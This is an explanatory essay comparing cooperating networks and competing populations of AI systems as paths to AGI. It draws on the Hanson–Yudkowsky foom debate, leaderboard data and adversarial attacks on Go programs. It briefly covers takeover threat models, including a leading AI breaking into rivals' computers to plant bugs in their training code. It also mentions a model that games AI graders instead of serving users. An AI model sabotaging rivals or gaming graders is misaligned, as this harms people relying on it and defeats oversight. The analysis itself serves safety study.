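# Cooperating or competing AGIs: which is more likely to produce a working general intelligence

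## The question and the two designs it compares

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do roughly the full range of cognitive tasks that people can do. People who expect AGI disagree about what will produce it, partly over how AI systems should be arranged to get there. In one design, many systems cooperate, pooling what they learn and growing as one system. In the other, a varied set of systems competes, so that the better ones leave more copies and the worse ones drop out. The question is which design is more likely to produce a working AGI.

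A working AGI has to run, be general, and do what its builders planned, where the builders may themselves be earlier AI systems. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz illustrates the last condition in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). In his account, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems and is very good at producing whatever an AI grader will score highly, but it has great trouble working out what the user wanted. A stronger system with the same tendencies might pass every test of generality and still not do what its builders planned.

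Judging generality also requires deciding whose abilities count. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. An unreleased model produced the proof, and a weaker one, GPT-6 Astra, translated it into formal language and checked it. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) concludes that abilities spread over several systems are not necessarily abilities of any one of them. In *AGIs as collectives*, Ngo (2020) thinks it might be useful to treat a group of agents as one AGI if they cooperate and together outperform any single member. The two views are compatible if a group counts as one system only when it takes in a task and returns a result without a person deciding which member does what.

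High test scores have not settled whether any existing system is an AGI. ARC Prize, which makes the ARC-AGI tests, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra scored 62.7% on unfamiliar, game-like environments without instructions, under the conditions ARC Prize applies to every company's model. Astra scored 99.9% when it could keep its hidden reasoning from one request to the next. ARC Prize still wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, did make that claim, without naming a definition or a test, and AGI Society replied that no generally accepted test exists.

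The argument intensified again in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude. Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, answered that AI still cannot drive the way a 17-year-old can after 20 hours of learning (NDTV, *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'*, 2026). Marcus argued that a real AGI would not have needed a mathematician to guide it (*Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, 2026).

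Neither objection is decisive. LeCun relies on driving and robotics, which some definitions of AGI leave out, and Marcus sets a standard that the median person would also fail, with or without guidance. But most people who use a lower standard don't think AI has met it either. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) require only median human performance on most cognitive tasks, and they judge current models superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough. Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, called Anthropic's newest model "almost" AGI in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. Shane Legg of DeepMind raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65% in late November, according to Inc. Russia, so he presumably thinks it has not arrived. No arrangement of AI systems has therefore produced an agreed AGI, and all the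 evidence about which arrangement is better is indirect.

### A network that grows as one, or a population that competes

A *cooperative network* is many AI systems that share results, divide work and grow as one system with a common aim. A *competing population* is several different AI systems. A test, a market or a research team compares them and keeps, copies or funds the better ones.

Genewein and colleagues sketch an extreme form of each design for societies of AIs beyond human level. One is a "super-collective" of near-identical members that continuously share knowledge. The other is a market of very diverse specialists and generalists. Genewein and colleagues don't favor either form and ask which will arise in which situation.

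The network has two advantages. Software can be copied perfectly, including its memory, so no member has to relearn what another already knows, and members can specialise. It is unclear how much specialisation helps today, since Genewein and colleagues think present-day AI collectives often gain from running in parallel and that their specialisation is often superficial. The population's advantage is that it tries several designs at once, which is useful because nobody knows in advance which will work.

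Either design can include AI systems that build, or help to build, a *successor*, meaning a new version or new system that replaces or follows them. *Recursive self-improvement* is a process in which AI improves the systems that carry out the next round of improvement. Genewein and colleagues describe several routes for it. AI can write better code and blueprints for the next system. It can also leave behind better data and tools, much as DeepMind's board-game program AlphaZero learned from games it had played against itself. The only one of these routes that needs a group is to divide labour and use the resources saved to grow and specialise further.

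A lone system that improves by repeatedly replacing itself forms a *single line*, a chain of versions in which each replaces the one before and nobody keeps an alternative. (Some self-rewriting coding agents avoid this by keeping an archive of earlier versions.) A cooperative network can also become a single line without anyone intending it, if all its members, even a million of them, switch to the same new version on the same day.

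### Five choices that the two labels bundle together

"Cooperate or compete" sounds like one decision, but it contains at least five, and a builder can make them separately.

The first is how many systems there are, which can be hard to count. Donald Hobson, commenting under Ngo's essay, doubted that there is a real division between one AI and several. He suggested imagining every cable between two sets of computers cut, and asking whether both sides would still show signs of pursuing a goal. By that test, a thousand copies of a capable agent are a thousand systems, but a network whose members can't pursue goals on their own may be only one.

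Hobson also offered a ladder for how different the systems are from one another. The bottom rung is bit-for-bit identical copies, so ten systems there are all of one kind. Above it come copies with different memories, then networks trained from a common ancestor, then networks of the same design with different random starting points, and finally systems with different architectures.

Systems can also differ in how much they share, exchanging finished results, raw experience, or even the learning signal itself. Genewein and colleagues point out that homogeneous systems can pool averaged gradient updates, the numerical corrections that training makes to a network. The closest form of sharing is therefore available to systems that are nearly the same, and these will tend to have the same faults.

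Selection is also separate from sharing and diversity. A network can share everything and still hold a contest for each new component, and a population can be very diverse without anyone choosing among its members. The last question is who accepts the successor. It could be the predecessor, a human team, paying customers or an automatic *acceptance test* that a successor must pass before it replaces its predecessor. If one body approves every update, even a huge network has only one check on its updates.

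Mixed designs are therefore common. Several rival research teams, somewhat different from one another, may share results while competing for money and staff, with each team approving its own next system. A company may run a million copies of one model that cooperate in daily work, but choose the next model through a tournament among candidates. Ngo's collective AGI is also mixed. Its members are fairly alike, perhaps identical at the start, but they cooperate because it suits each of them, without a central training process that makes them do so.

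### What one bad replacement can cost

A *single point of failure* is a part whose failure alone brings down the whole system. In a single line, every replacement is a single point of failure because the old version is gone.

Suppose each replacement has a 1% chance of introducing a fatal flaw that nobody detects in time. The line then has a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰, about 37%, of surviving 100 replacements. The true rate of such flaws is unknown, and it may change as systems grow more complicated.

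If ten such lines run side by side independently, each fails at some point with probability 0.634. All ten fail with probability 0.634¹⁰, about 1%, so at least one survives about 99% of the time.

That result depends entirely on the lines failing independently. An *independent flaw* affects one line and has no bearing on the others. A *shared flaw* is common to several systems and makes them fail together. It may come from the same training data, a common ancestor or software they all use. Suppose half of the risk is shared, so that each round brings a 0.5% chance of a flaw that hits all ten lines and, for each line, a 0.5% chance of a flaw of its own. The probability that no shared flaw occurs in 100 rounds is 0.995¹⁰⁰, about 61%, and the chance that any line survives cannot exceed that, however many lines there are.

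| Arrangement | Calculation | Chance that at least one line survives 100 replacements |
|---|---|---|
| One line, no test | 0.99¹⁰⁰ | about 37% |
| Ten fully independent lines | 1 − 0.634¹⁰ | about 99% |
| Ten lines, half of the risk shared | 0.995¹⁰⁰ × (1 − 0.394¹⁰) | about 61% |
| One line, a test that catches 90% of fatal flaws, and rollback | 0.999¹⁰⁰ | about 90% |

So the independence of the lines matters more than how many there are. When half of the risk is shared, a second line raises the chance of survival from 37% to 51%, and a third raises it to 57%. The other seven together add about four points, and a thousand more would add essentially nothing.

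The last row of the table is again a single line, but with an acceptance test that catches nine in ten fatal flaws. The risk per replacement falls to about 0.1%, and the line survives about 90% of the time. Without a test, it takes about five fully independent lines to do as well. The test helps only if the old version is kept, so that the line can return to it when the test finds a flaw. This is easy for software, and Genewein and colleagues list backup and restore among the basic advantages of digital systems over biological ones.

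Combining the two methods helps less if all ten lines rely on the same test. If the flaws that the test misses are independent, survival is close to certain, but if they are all shared because the test has a blind spot, ten lines have the same chance of survival as one, about 90%.

Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis illustrates both kinds of flaw. It runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify mathematical arguments. Independent mathematicians checked it with several different proof-checking programs, and Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* explains that it could be wrong only if all of those programs had unnoticed bugs. But all the programs read the same formal statement of the theorem, so none of them would catch a mistake in translating the Riemann hypothesis into Lean. An AGI's successor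 is a much harder case than a theorem, because a system may be unable to prove that its successor will work as planned.

A population also needs some way to tell which survivor works. The 99% figure doesn't account for this, because it counts a success whenever at least one line is sound. If fatal flaws make a system stop, the sound lines are easy to find. But a flawed system may keep running and look healthy while it does something other than what its builders planned. After 100 replacements, on average fewer than four of the ten independent lines are sound. Without a test, a person has to pick one at random and is right about 37% of the time, the same chance as with a single line. Genewein and colleagues call the broader difficulty the "Evaluation Problem". Nobody yet knows how to build evaluations that measure general intelligence, keep working above human level and grow as fast as the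 systems under test.

Ten lines sharing a fixed budget each get a tenth of the computing power. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that effective compute, which combines better chips, more spending and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, each of the ten lines would run roughly a year behind a single line that had the whole budget. That delay seems well worth accepting if it raises the chance of survival from 37% to 99%, but much less so if shared flaws limit the chance to 61%. The lines could recover some of the lost time by sharing their results, but any flaw in what they share would spread to all of them.

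## One self-improving AI or an economy of many: the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

Running ten lines side by side is only an option while ten lines exist. If one project gets so far ahead that the others stop mattering, the world has a single line whether or not anyone planned it. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued over how likely this is in a long series of blog posts in late 2008, which *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects. ("Foom" is slang for an AI improving its own abilities very quickly.)

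### Hanson's tool company

Hanson began with an imaginary firm called UberTool. Tools help people improve other tools, sometimes in a loop where A helps improve B, B helps improve C, and C helps improve A. If the loop is short and the help is strong, the whole set can improve quickly. UberTool plans to spend millions on one such set, keep its main improvements to itself, and come into the open only when its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance. Bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly, and by his count no more than three in human history have substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

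His real example was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools, and then led a skilled team that worked on this for years. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. The tools don't seem to have made the team radically productive, even at improving the tools themselves.

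Hanson's explanation is that a good tool needs "thousands of small insights" as well as a few big ones, and that small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. He doubted that seeing a demonstration of modern tools would have made much difference to Engelbart. If Hanson is right, a project that works in secret gives up most of the improvements other people make and falls behind rivals that trade.

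### How lumpy improvements are and how well they transfer

Hanson then listed factors that determine how far the best competitor gets ahead of the others. The gap is larger if quality depends on a few crucial choices, which he calls "lumpy" design, and if winning once makes it easier to win again. It is smaller if competitors need inputs from each other, if information leaks, and if they share standards that let them use the leaked information. Hanson thinks leaks explain why the winners in farming and industry were much less dominant than the winner at the origin of life, where one form seems to have eliminated every trace of the others.

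Yudkowsky agreed with every factor on the list and added more, two of which matter most here. The first is how much the competitors' designs differ. If two AIs work in different ways, a part made for one may not fit the other, so a leak is less useful. The second is "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own next round or changes its own structure. An engineer with a better text editor writes the next editor slightly faster, but her brain stays the same, whereas an AI that improves its own learning algorithm also gets better at finding the next improvement. Yudkowsky focused mostly on these two factors and the advantage of earlier wins, which he thought explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart didn't.

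Hanson answered that he wasn't sure he understood recursivity, and that he didn't see why AIs would have more cumulative advantage than human teams with tools. The two mostly agree about which factors matter, but disagree about how lumpy the improvements to an AI will be and how easily they will transfer between systems. Engelbart's failure is weak evidence on either point, since it is a single case and his improvement loop depended on human brains, which his tools didn't change.

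Yudkowsky returned to the problem of transfer in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a 2013 technical report. Even if knowledge helps produce more knowledge, the leading country doesn't pull further and further away from the rest, because knowledge crosses borders. A leading AI could therefore pull away if its improvements didn't spread to others, but growth would be distributed if they did.

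Both scenarios depend on cooperation. In Yudkowsky's, the parts of one system share everything with each other and little with outsiders, and the system can win without being good at dealing with anyone else. In Hanson's, rivals cooperate by trading, and the competing population does better the more its members exchange.

Shared standards and leaks keep rival projects close together, but they also make the projects more likely to share a flaw, so having several provides less insurance. Differences in design would make the projects fail independently, but would also help one of them pull away. A population of projects is therefore most likely to last when it gives the least protection per member.

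Hanson noted in passing that someone who cares mainly about how good the winner is should want more variation among competitors. He also pointed out that as the number of competitors grows, the best one exceeds the average by more but the second best by less. Both points favour a large and varied population if the aim is to get at least one working AGI, provided somebody can tell which member is best.

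### Many services or many copies

The engineer Eric Drexler proposed one version of an "economy of many" in 2019, called Comprehensive AI Services. In his picture, general capability comes from many AI services that each do a particular kind of task, and one of those tasks is developing new services. Recursive self-improvement can then happen across the economy without any single system rewriting itself. Researchers have built small markets of AI programs, but nothing close to this scale.

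Ngo distinguishes Drexler's services from his own idea of a collective AGI. Developers train the services on very different tasks, and a service needn't be generally intelligent. Each member of Ngo's collective is a general intelligence that can take on several roles and might have large-scale goals of its own. If the collective loses one member, another can do its job, but a shared flaw could stop all of them. Drexler's services are less alike, so they are less likely to share a flaw. But a service with no substitute is a single point of failure for everything that depends on it, and losing the service that develops the others would do the most damage.

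Ngo also compares a collective with a single AGI that can do the same amount of intellectual work. Training one system end to end makes its parts fit together well, which is why he thinks a human with a brain twice as large would be much more intelligent than two ordinary humans collaborating. But tightly fitted parts are hard to rearrange, while a collective could redesign how its members share information and divide work, just as people find it much easier to improve how they work together than to improve their brains.

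Donald Hobson was unconvinced by the last step, because many of the reasons brains are hard to modify don't apply to software, and he saw no evidence that an AGI's internal structure must be hard to change. If he is right, a single AGI might have both the efficiency and the flexibility, which would make Yudkowsky's scenario more plausible.

Ngo describes another weakness of collectives, drawn from research on training several agents together. When a group succeeds or fails as a whole, it is hard to tell whose actions led to the result. An agent that starts to learn a useful skill may at first get in the way of the others, which lowers the group's reward and teaches the agent to stop trying. The group can therefore lose an improvement that would have helped later, even though no member is working against the others.

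In a comment on the same essay, Wei Dai, a frequent writer on AI risk, pointed to his argument that AGI will drastically increase economies of scale. For example, AIs with the same aim could avoid many of the coordination problems that limit large human organisations. Ngo doubted that this would matter much, because he expected the gains from easier coordination to be small compared with the differences in intelligence between AGIs. He also asked how anyone would know that an AGI was aligned, meaning that it was trying to do what people wanted, before giving it all the resources. I think Ngo's second reply is stronger, because it applies even if the economies of scale are enormous.

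### How fast a leader would have to improve

In *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), the AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that one AI can pull ahead of all the others only if its capability doubles in much less time than its lead over the nearest rival. Suppose the leader and the rival follow the same exponential curve, with a doubling time of T and the rival a time L behind. The leader is then 2^(L/T) times as capable as the rival. With a lead of seven weeks, the leader is about 10% more capable if capability doubles every year, twice as capable if it doubles every seven weeks, and 128 times as capable if it doubles every week.

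Early arguments for a sudden takeover used doubling times of seconds to hours, based on the view that an AGI would think at about the clock speed of a computer chip. Millidge points out that today's models produce at most a few thousand tokens (pieces of words) per second, and that training a successor commonly takes three to six months. He also suspects that returns to self-improvement diminish, because AI developers have needed exponentially growing resources to keep progress steady. If so, rivals would gradually catch up. Chips and electricity also take months or years to obtain, however clever the AI is.

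He leans only weakly towards this conclusion, and there are good reasons for caution. An AI might learn new skills while it works, as people do, without anyone training a new model. Developers can also change the software around a model much faster than they can change the model itself. Either could greatly shorten the doubling time.

A leader might still win slowly, by compounding a small advantage. Millidge thinks AIs could grow much larger than human organisations before coordination problems slow them down, since they could exchange their internal states directly at the speed of computer networks. But he expects the weaker AIs to form a coalition against the leader, as players do in multiplayer strategy games. An AI that can beat any one rival may be unable to beat several at once. The coalition would only work if the rivals noticed the threat in time. Millidge grants that a leader might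 break into their computers and plant small, hard-to-find bugs in their training code, which would ruin the rival AIs when they were needed.

He argues for a population because it gets several attempts. Alignment researchers in 2015 would almost certainly have failed to make GPT-4 behave well on the first try, without seeing it or its precursors. A few years of trial and error on earlier systems produced methods that worked reasonably well. But a single developer without competitors can also learn from its own earlier models, as long as it can still replace a bad one. The argument therefore counts more against an AI that nobody can replace than against a single line of models.

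### Seventeen leaders in 28 months

The Capabilities Index from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines more than 50 benchmarks into one score for each model. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. From then until June 2026, 17 models held the lead, for a median of about seven weeks and never for longer than 98 days.

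The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes this as the lead changing hands 17 times, but Epoch AI counts models, not companies, and OpenAI's new models often overtook its own earlier ones. By the scores and release dates in Epoch AI's data, OpenAI had the top model for all but about six weeks between September 2024 and June 2026. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro each led for roughly three weeks. The lead was therefore much more stable by company than the median of seven weeks suggests.

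But the lead was also very thin. In June 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0, a difference far smaller than the uncertainty in either score. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so 0.3 points is about a week of progress. Any compounding advantage from OpenAI's earlier wins hadn't produced a visible gap by June.

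Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, are the closest thing to a lumpy improvement in these data. OpenAI released the first ones in September 2024, and the best score has since risen more than twice as fast as it did among models without this ability. That looks like the kind of crucial idea Yudkowsky's argument depends on. But the idea spread quickly, and OpenAI's lead over other companies lasted only about six months, until Google released a better reasoning model.

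Developers further from the frontier also stay fairly close to it. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Epoch AI also found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

All this fits Hanson's picture of close rivals and fast diffusion better than it fits a runaway leader. It is less clear that trade or leaks keep the rivals close. Companies with similar budgets and chips and access to the same published research might reach similar scores without copying anything, and a benchmark index can't separate the two explanations.

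The data also come from a period in which people directed most AI research, even though AI systems were doing a growing part of it. Yudkowsky's mechanism requires each round of an AI's self-improvement to drive the next. Millidge, who thinks a single dominant AI is unlikely, notes that the opposing view also predicts a close race before one system pulls far ahead. A lead of a few weeks is therefore reassuring only while training a successor takes months. If automated research cut that time to days, the same lead would allow many rounds of improvement.

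## Game-playing programs: a single line of champions and a league of rivals

By 2017, a game-playing program could go through hundreds of rounds of improvement in a few days. These programs are old by AI standards, but they still give the cleanest comparison between a single line of champions and a league of rivals, because a game has a clear result.

### AlphaGo Zero's test for a new champion

In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international Go titles. AlphaGo had learned partly from records of human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, which started from random moves and learned only from the rules and games against itself.

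Three processes ran at the same time. In the first, the current champion played itself in batches of 25,000 games. For each position, a neural network suggested moves and estimated the chance of winning, and a search then explored 1,600 possible continuations before the program moved. The search usually found a much stronger move than the network had suggested.

The second process trained the network on positions from the latest 500,000 games, bringing its suggested moves closer to those the search had chosen and its estimates closer to the actual results. The improved network strengthened the search, which then produced better games for training.

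The third process was an acceptance test. After every 1,000 training steps, the new network played 400 games against the champion. If it won more than 55% of them, it became the champion and played the next training games. Otherwise the old champion kept that role.

The margin was meant to filter out luck. A candidate exactly as good as the champion would win at least 221 of the 400 games only about 2% of the time. But a slightly better candidate, one that would win 52% of games in the long run, would pass only about 10% of the time. Rejecting such a candidate did little harm, because training continued either way and produced another candidate 1,000 steps later. The tests also added few games, only 400 for roughly every 7,000 training games.

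After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100–0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. A larger network, trained for 40 days, won 89–11 against AlphaGo Master, which used the same learning method but started from human games. Learning went smoothly throughout, without the swings in performance and forgetting that earlier research had led people to expect.

Later Go programs varied the test. David Wu's KataGo, described in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), required a candidate to win only 100 of 200 games. An equally good candidate passes just over half the time, and one that would win only 48% of games in the long run still passes about 30% of the time. KataGo's test therefore catches a collapse but misses many small declines. Another program, described in *Score vs. Winrate in Score-Based Games* (2022), kept the 55% rule over 400 games but trained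 its network to win by as many points as possible. Its test measured wins while training rewarded points, which is useful if learning to win by more points might not lead to more wins.

### AlphaZero drops the test

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) removed the contest in AlphaZero, the program described in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. Training continually updated AlphaZero's single network, and the latest version always played the next games, whether or not it was better than the one before.

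AlphaZero still beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero by 60 games to 40. If the two had been equally strong, AlphaZero would have won 60 or more games about 3% of the time. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), calls the improvement slight.

The match doesn't isolate the effect of dropping the test, because several other things changed. AlphaZero's training used twice as many positions in each update as AlphaGo Zero's, which probably helped. But it went without the extra training examples that AlphaGo Zero got from the symmetry of the Go board, which probably hurt. DeepMind also didn't repeat the much longer training run that had produced the strongest AlphaGo Zero. The result shows that a single line can reach superhuman strength without an acceptance test, but it doesn't show that the test was useless.

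A likely reason is that a bad update to AlphaZero did no lasting damage. The rules still determined who won each game and the search still improved on the network's suggestions, so later training could repair a weaker network. But in the survival calculation for a single line, one bad replacement was fatal. Testing new versions matters much more if a bad one can damage the process that would have corrected it.

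### The ring that KataGo couldn't see

KataGo also learned from games against itself, and by 2022 it was the strongest publicly available Go program. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, froze a copy of it and trained a second program solely to beat that copy.

The attacker began with random moves and learned only from its own side of each game, because it was meant to exploit KataGo, not imitate it. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, whereas a program in ordinary self-play models its opponent as a copy of itself. The researchers first trained the attacker against an early, weaker version of KataGo. Once it won often enough, they moved it on to later versions, then to versions that searched more deeply.

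The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, and training it took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The researchers then gave KataGo a rule against such passes, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

So the researchers trained another attacker against the repaired version of KataGo. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captured the whole ring. With 4,096 search steps per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, but the new attacker beat it in 97.3% of 1,000 games. Even with ten million steps, which take over an hour per move on an expensive home computer, KataGo lost 72% of 50 games. Training this attacker took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

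The attacker is weak enough at Go that human amateurs beat it. For most of a losing game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, often until one move before it lost the ring. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the attack from the game records and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones, a handicap with which a human professional would almost never lose.

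### Why self-play missed it

Self-play finds weaknesses that are easy to exploit, because a program that stumbles on one starts winning with it. But to exploit the ring, one side had to play moves that looked hopeless to a network that considered the ring safe. Since both sides used that network, neither was likely to attempt the capture, so neither learned that it worked. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, suggest a similar explanation, that playing an opponent with identical strength and reasoning discourages exploration.

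An acceptance test like AlphaGo Zero's has the same blind spot. If neither the champion nor the candidate ever attacks the ring, the test can't reveal the flaw, and playing four million games instead of 400 wouldn't help much.

The flaw had been in KataGo for a long time. The attack trained on its latest network also worked well against a network from about a quarter of the way through its training, but not against an even earlier one. A program that tests itself only against its own versions can therefore keep a flaw through most of its training while becoming much stronger. Many amateurs and professionals had practised with KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the flaw before.

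Having several programs gave little protection, because programs from different developers shared a flaw. People have used the ring attack to beat Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, Sai and FineArt. The trained attacker transferred less well, winning only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo without further training. The details of the weakness seem to vary between programs, but anyone who understands the idea can adapt the attack.

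### Three defences that failed

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The old attacker's win rate soon fell, and in one test it won none of 50 games. But after more training against the improved KataGo, the attacker won 47% of 400 games, using a slightly different ring.

Tseng and colleagues then tested whether longer training of this kind would be enough. Against KataGo's strongest network from the end of 2023, a new ring attacker won 65% of games. Another attacker found an unrelated trick that made KataGo give away two stones for no reason. It won 91% of games, though KataGo searched less deeply in those games. The developers added examples of both attacks to the training games, but another ring attacker still beat the May 2024 network in 56% of games, even when KataGo used 65,536 search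 steps per move.

The second defence, an arms race, made KataGo harder to beat but did not remove the flaw. For nine rounds, the researchers trained KataGo to resist the latest attacker and then trained the attacker to beat the new KataGo. The final defender reliably beat every attacker it had trained against, but the ninth attacker, trained to beat that final version, still won 42% of games at the highest search setting. A fresh attacker, with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, won 81% of games at 512 search steps, though only 4% at 4,096.

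Finally, the researchers tried a different type of network. KataGo used a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbouring areas of the board, so it might have had trouble recognising that a large ring was connected. A transformer, the type of network behind language models, processes the whole board at once. The researchers trained one through self-play until it reached the level of top human players, but it still lost 78% of its games against a ring attacker.

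Tseng and colleagues conclude that the cause is probably either AlphaZero-style training or deep learning more generally. If so, changing the architecture may not be enough to make systems independent, because systems that learn in the same way may still fail together.

The arms race was a small competition between one defender and one line of attackers, which kept finding variations of the same kind of attack. Tseng and colleagues say the two main gaps are too little diversity in training and defences that generalise poorly. Like Wang and colleagues, they suggest that training against a population of opponents might work better.

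### Rock, paper, scissors

In Go, the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats human professionals, and even amateurs beat the attacker. This is *circular superiority*, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Czarnecki and colleagues argued in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) that such circles become less important in real games as players get better, but KataGo, which plays at a superhuman level, is a counterexample.

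A single line of champions can go in circles without making any progress. Suppose a program that plays rock, paper, scissors always chooses rock. Training produces a successor that beats it by always choosing paper. The next version always chooses scissors, and the third replacement always chooses rock, just as the original did. Each replacement beats its predecessor in every game, so each would pass AlphaGo Zero's test with 400 wins out of 400.

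Balduzzi and colleagues explain in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) that self-play assumes a version that beats the last one also beats all the earlier ones, which isn't true in rock, paper, scissors.

One solution is to train each version against an equal mixture of all the earlier ones, a method known as fictitious self-play. The second version still plays paper. The third now faces both rock and paper, so it should play paper again, which wins half the games and draws the other half, whereas scissors would win half and lose half. Over many rounds, the mixture of versions approaches one-third each of rock, paper and scissors. No opponent can beat that mixture on average, though any single version in it can be beaten.

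StarCraft II, a video game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight, has many such circles. Players can't see most of what their opponents are building, so they have to commit to a plan early, as in rock, paper, scissors. To simplify, an early attack beats a player who spends everything on economic growth, a careful defence beats the early attack, and economic growth eventually beats the careful defence.

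### AlphaStar's league

*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes how DeepMind's StarCraft program AlphaStar used a league of agents with different jobs. All the agents began by imitating human players from a collection of 971,000 recorded games. Twelve of them then kept learning for 44 days. From time to time the system saved a frozen copy of an agent as a permanent opponent, and the league ended with almost 900 players.

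Three of the twelve were *main agents*, one for each of the game's three factions, which DeepMind wanted to make strong. A main agent played 35% of its games against current main agents and 50% against frozen players. The remaining 15% included games against former main agents it could no longer beat. Frozen opponents came up more often if they were harder for the main agent to beat. In the simplest version of this rule, an opponent it beats half the time comes up five times as often as one it beats 90% of the time, and an opponent it always beats never comes up.

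Another three were *main exploiters*, which played only against the current main agents and looked for their weaknesses. An exploiter didn't have to play well against anyone else. After a frozen copy of it joined the league, it could go back to imitating humans and look for a different weakness.

The last six were *league exploiters*, which played against all the frozen players and looked for flaws shared across the league.

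The exploiters compete with the main agent in each match, but the league is cooperative in purpose because they exist to improve that agent. *An Empirical Study on Google Research Football Multi-agent Scenarios* (2023), which used the same kind of league for a football game, states explicitly that the exploiter finds a weakness and then helps the main agent fix it by adding a copy of itself to the opponents. An exploiter never takes the main agent's place, however often it wins. An ordinary competing population would keep the winner and drop the loser, whereas AlphaStar's league keeps the losing main agent, which learns from the defeat.

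### What the league added

The final AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, StarCraft's highest rank, with all three factions and was rated above 99.8% of ranked human players. To see which parts of the system mattered, Vinyals and colleagues ran smaller experiments with one map and one faction. They measured strength in Elo points, a rating on which a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. They measured forgetting by the main agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions.

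| Training opponents of the main agent | Elo | Win rate against its hardest past version |
|---|---|---|
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, hardest ones most often | 1,273 | 70% |
| Only itself | 1,519 | 46% |
| Itself and hard past versions, half each | 1,540 | 71% |
| The same, plus main exploiters | 1,693 | – |
| The same, plus main and league exploiters | 1,824 | – |

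Plain self-play made the agent strong quickly. Adding past versions as opponents raised its rating by only 21 points, so a builder who looked only at ratings would have seen little reason to keep them. But with plain self-play, the agent on average lost more than half its games against at least one earlier version of itself, and mixing in past opponents largely fixed that. Training only against past versions made the agent much weaker.

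The exploiters made the larger difference in strength. With both kinds of exploiter, the main agent was rated 305 points above plain self-play, which corresponds to winning about 85% of games. A separate score for how hard the whole league was to exploit rose from 6% with main agents only to 35% with main exploiters added and 62% with both kinds of exploiter.

Some of that gain may come from extra computing power. In the full league, each of the twelve agents ran on its own 32 specialised chips, and *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that using three types of agent significantly increases the computation needed for training. The small experiments limited the number of training steps, but if the limit applied to each agent separately, adding exploiters also added computation. Plain self-play with the same total computation might have narrowed the gap.

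Human data mattered even more than the league. The main agent reached a rating of 149 without it, compared with 1,540 when it used human games in every way the researchers had devised. Much of the variety in AlphaStar's strategies therefore came from people. The exploiters were also less independent of the main agents than their different roles suggest, because all of them had learned from the same players.

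It is unclear how many flaws the league left behind. The main exploiters did worse over time, which Vinyals and colleagues take as a sign that the main agents became more robust. *TStarBot-X* (2020) describes a later StarCraft league with one main agent and eight exploiters. It interprets the same trend to mean that AlphaStar's main exploiters could rarely catch up with the main agent, and that the computing power spent on them would have been better used elsewhere. The exploiters in TStarBot-X's own league stayed competitive throughout.

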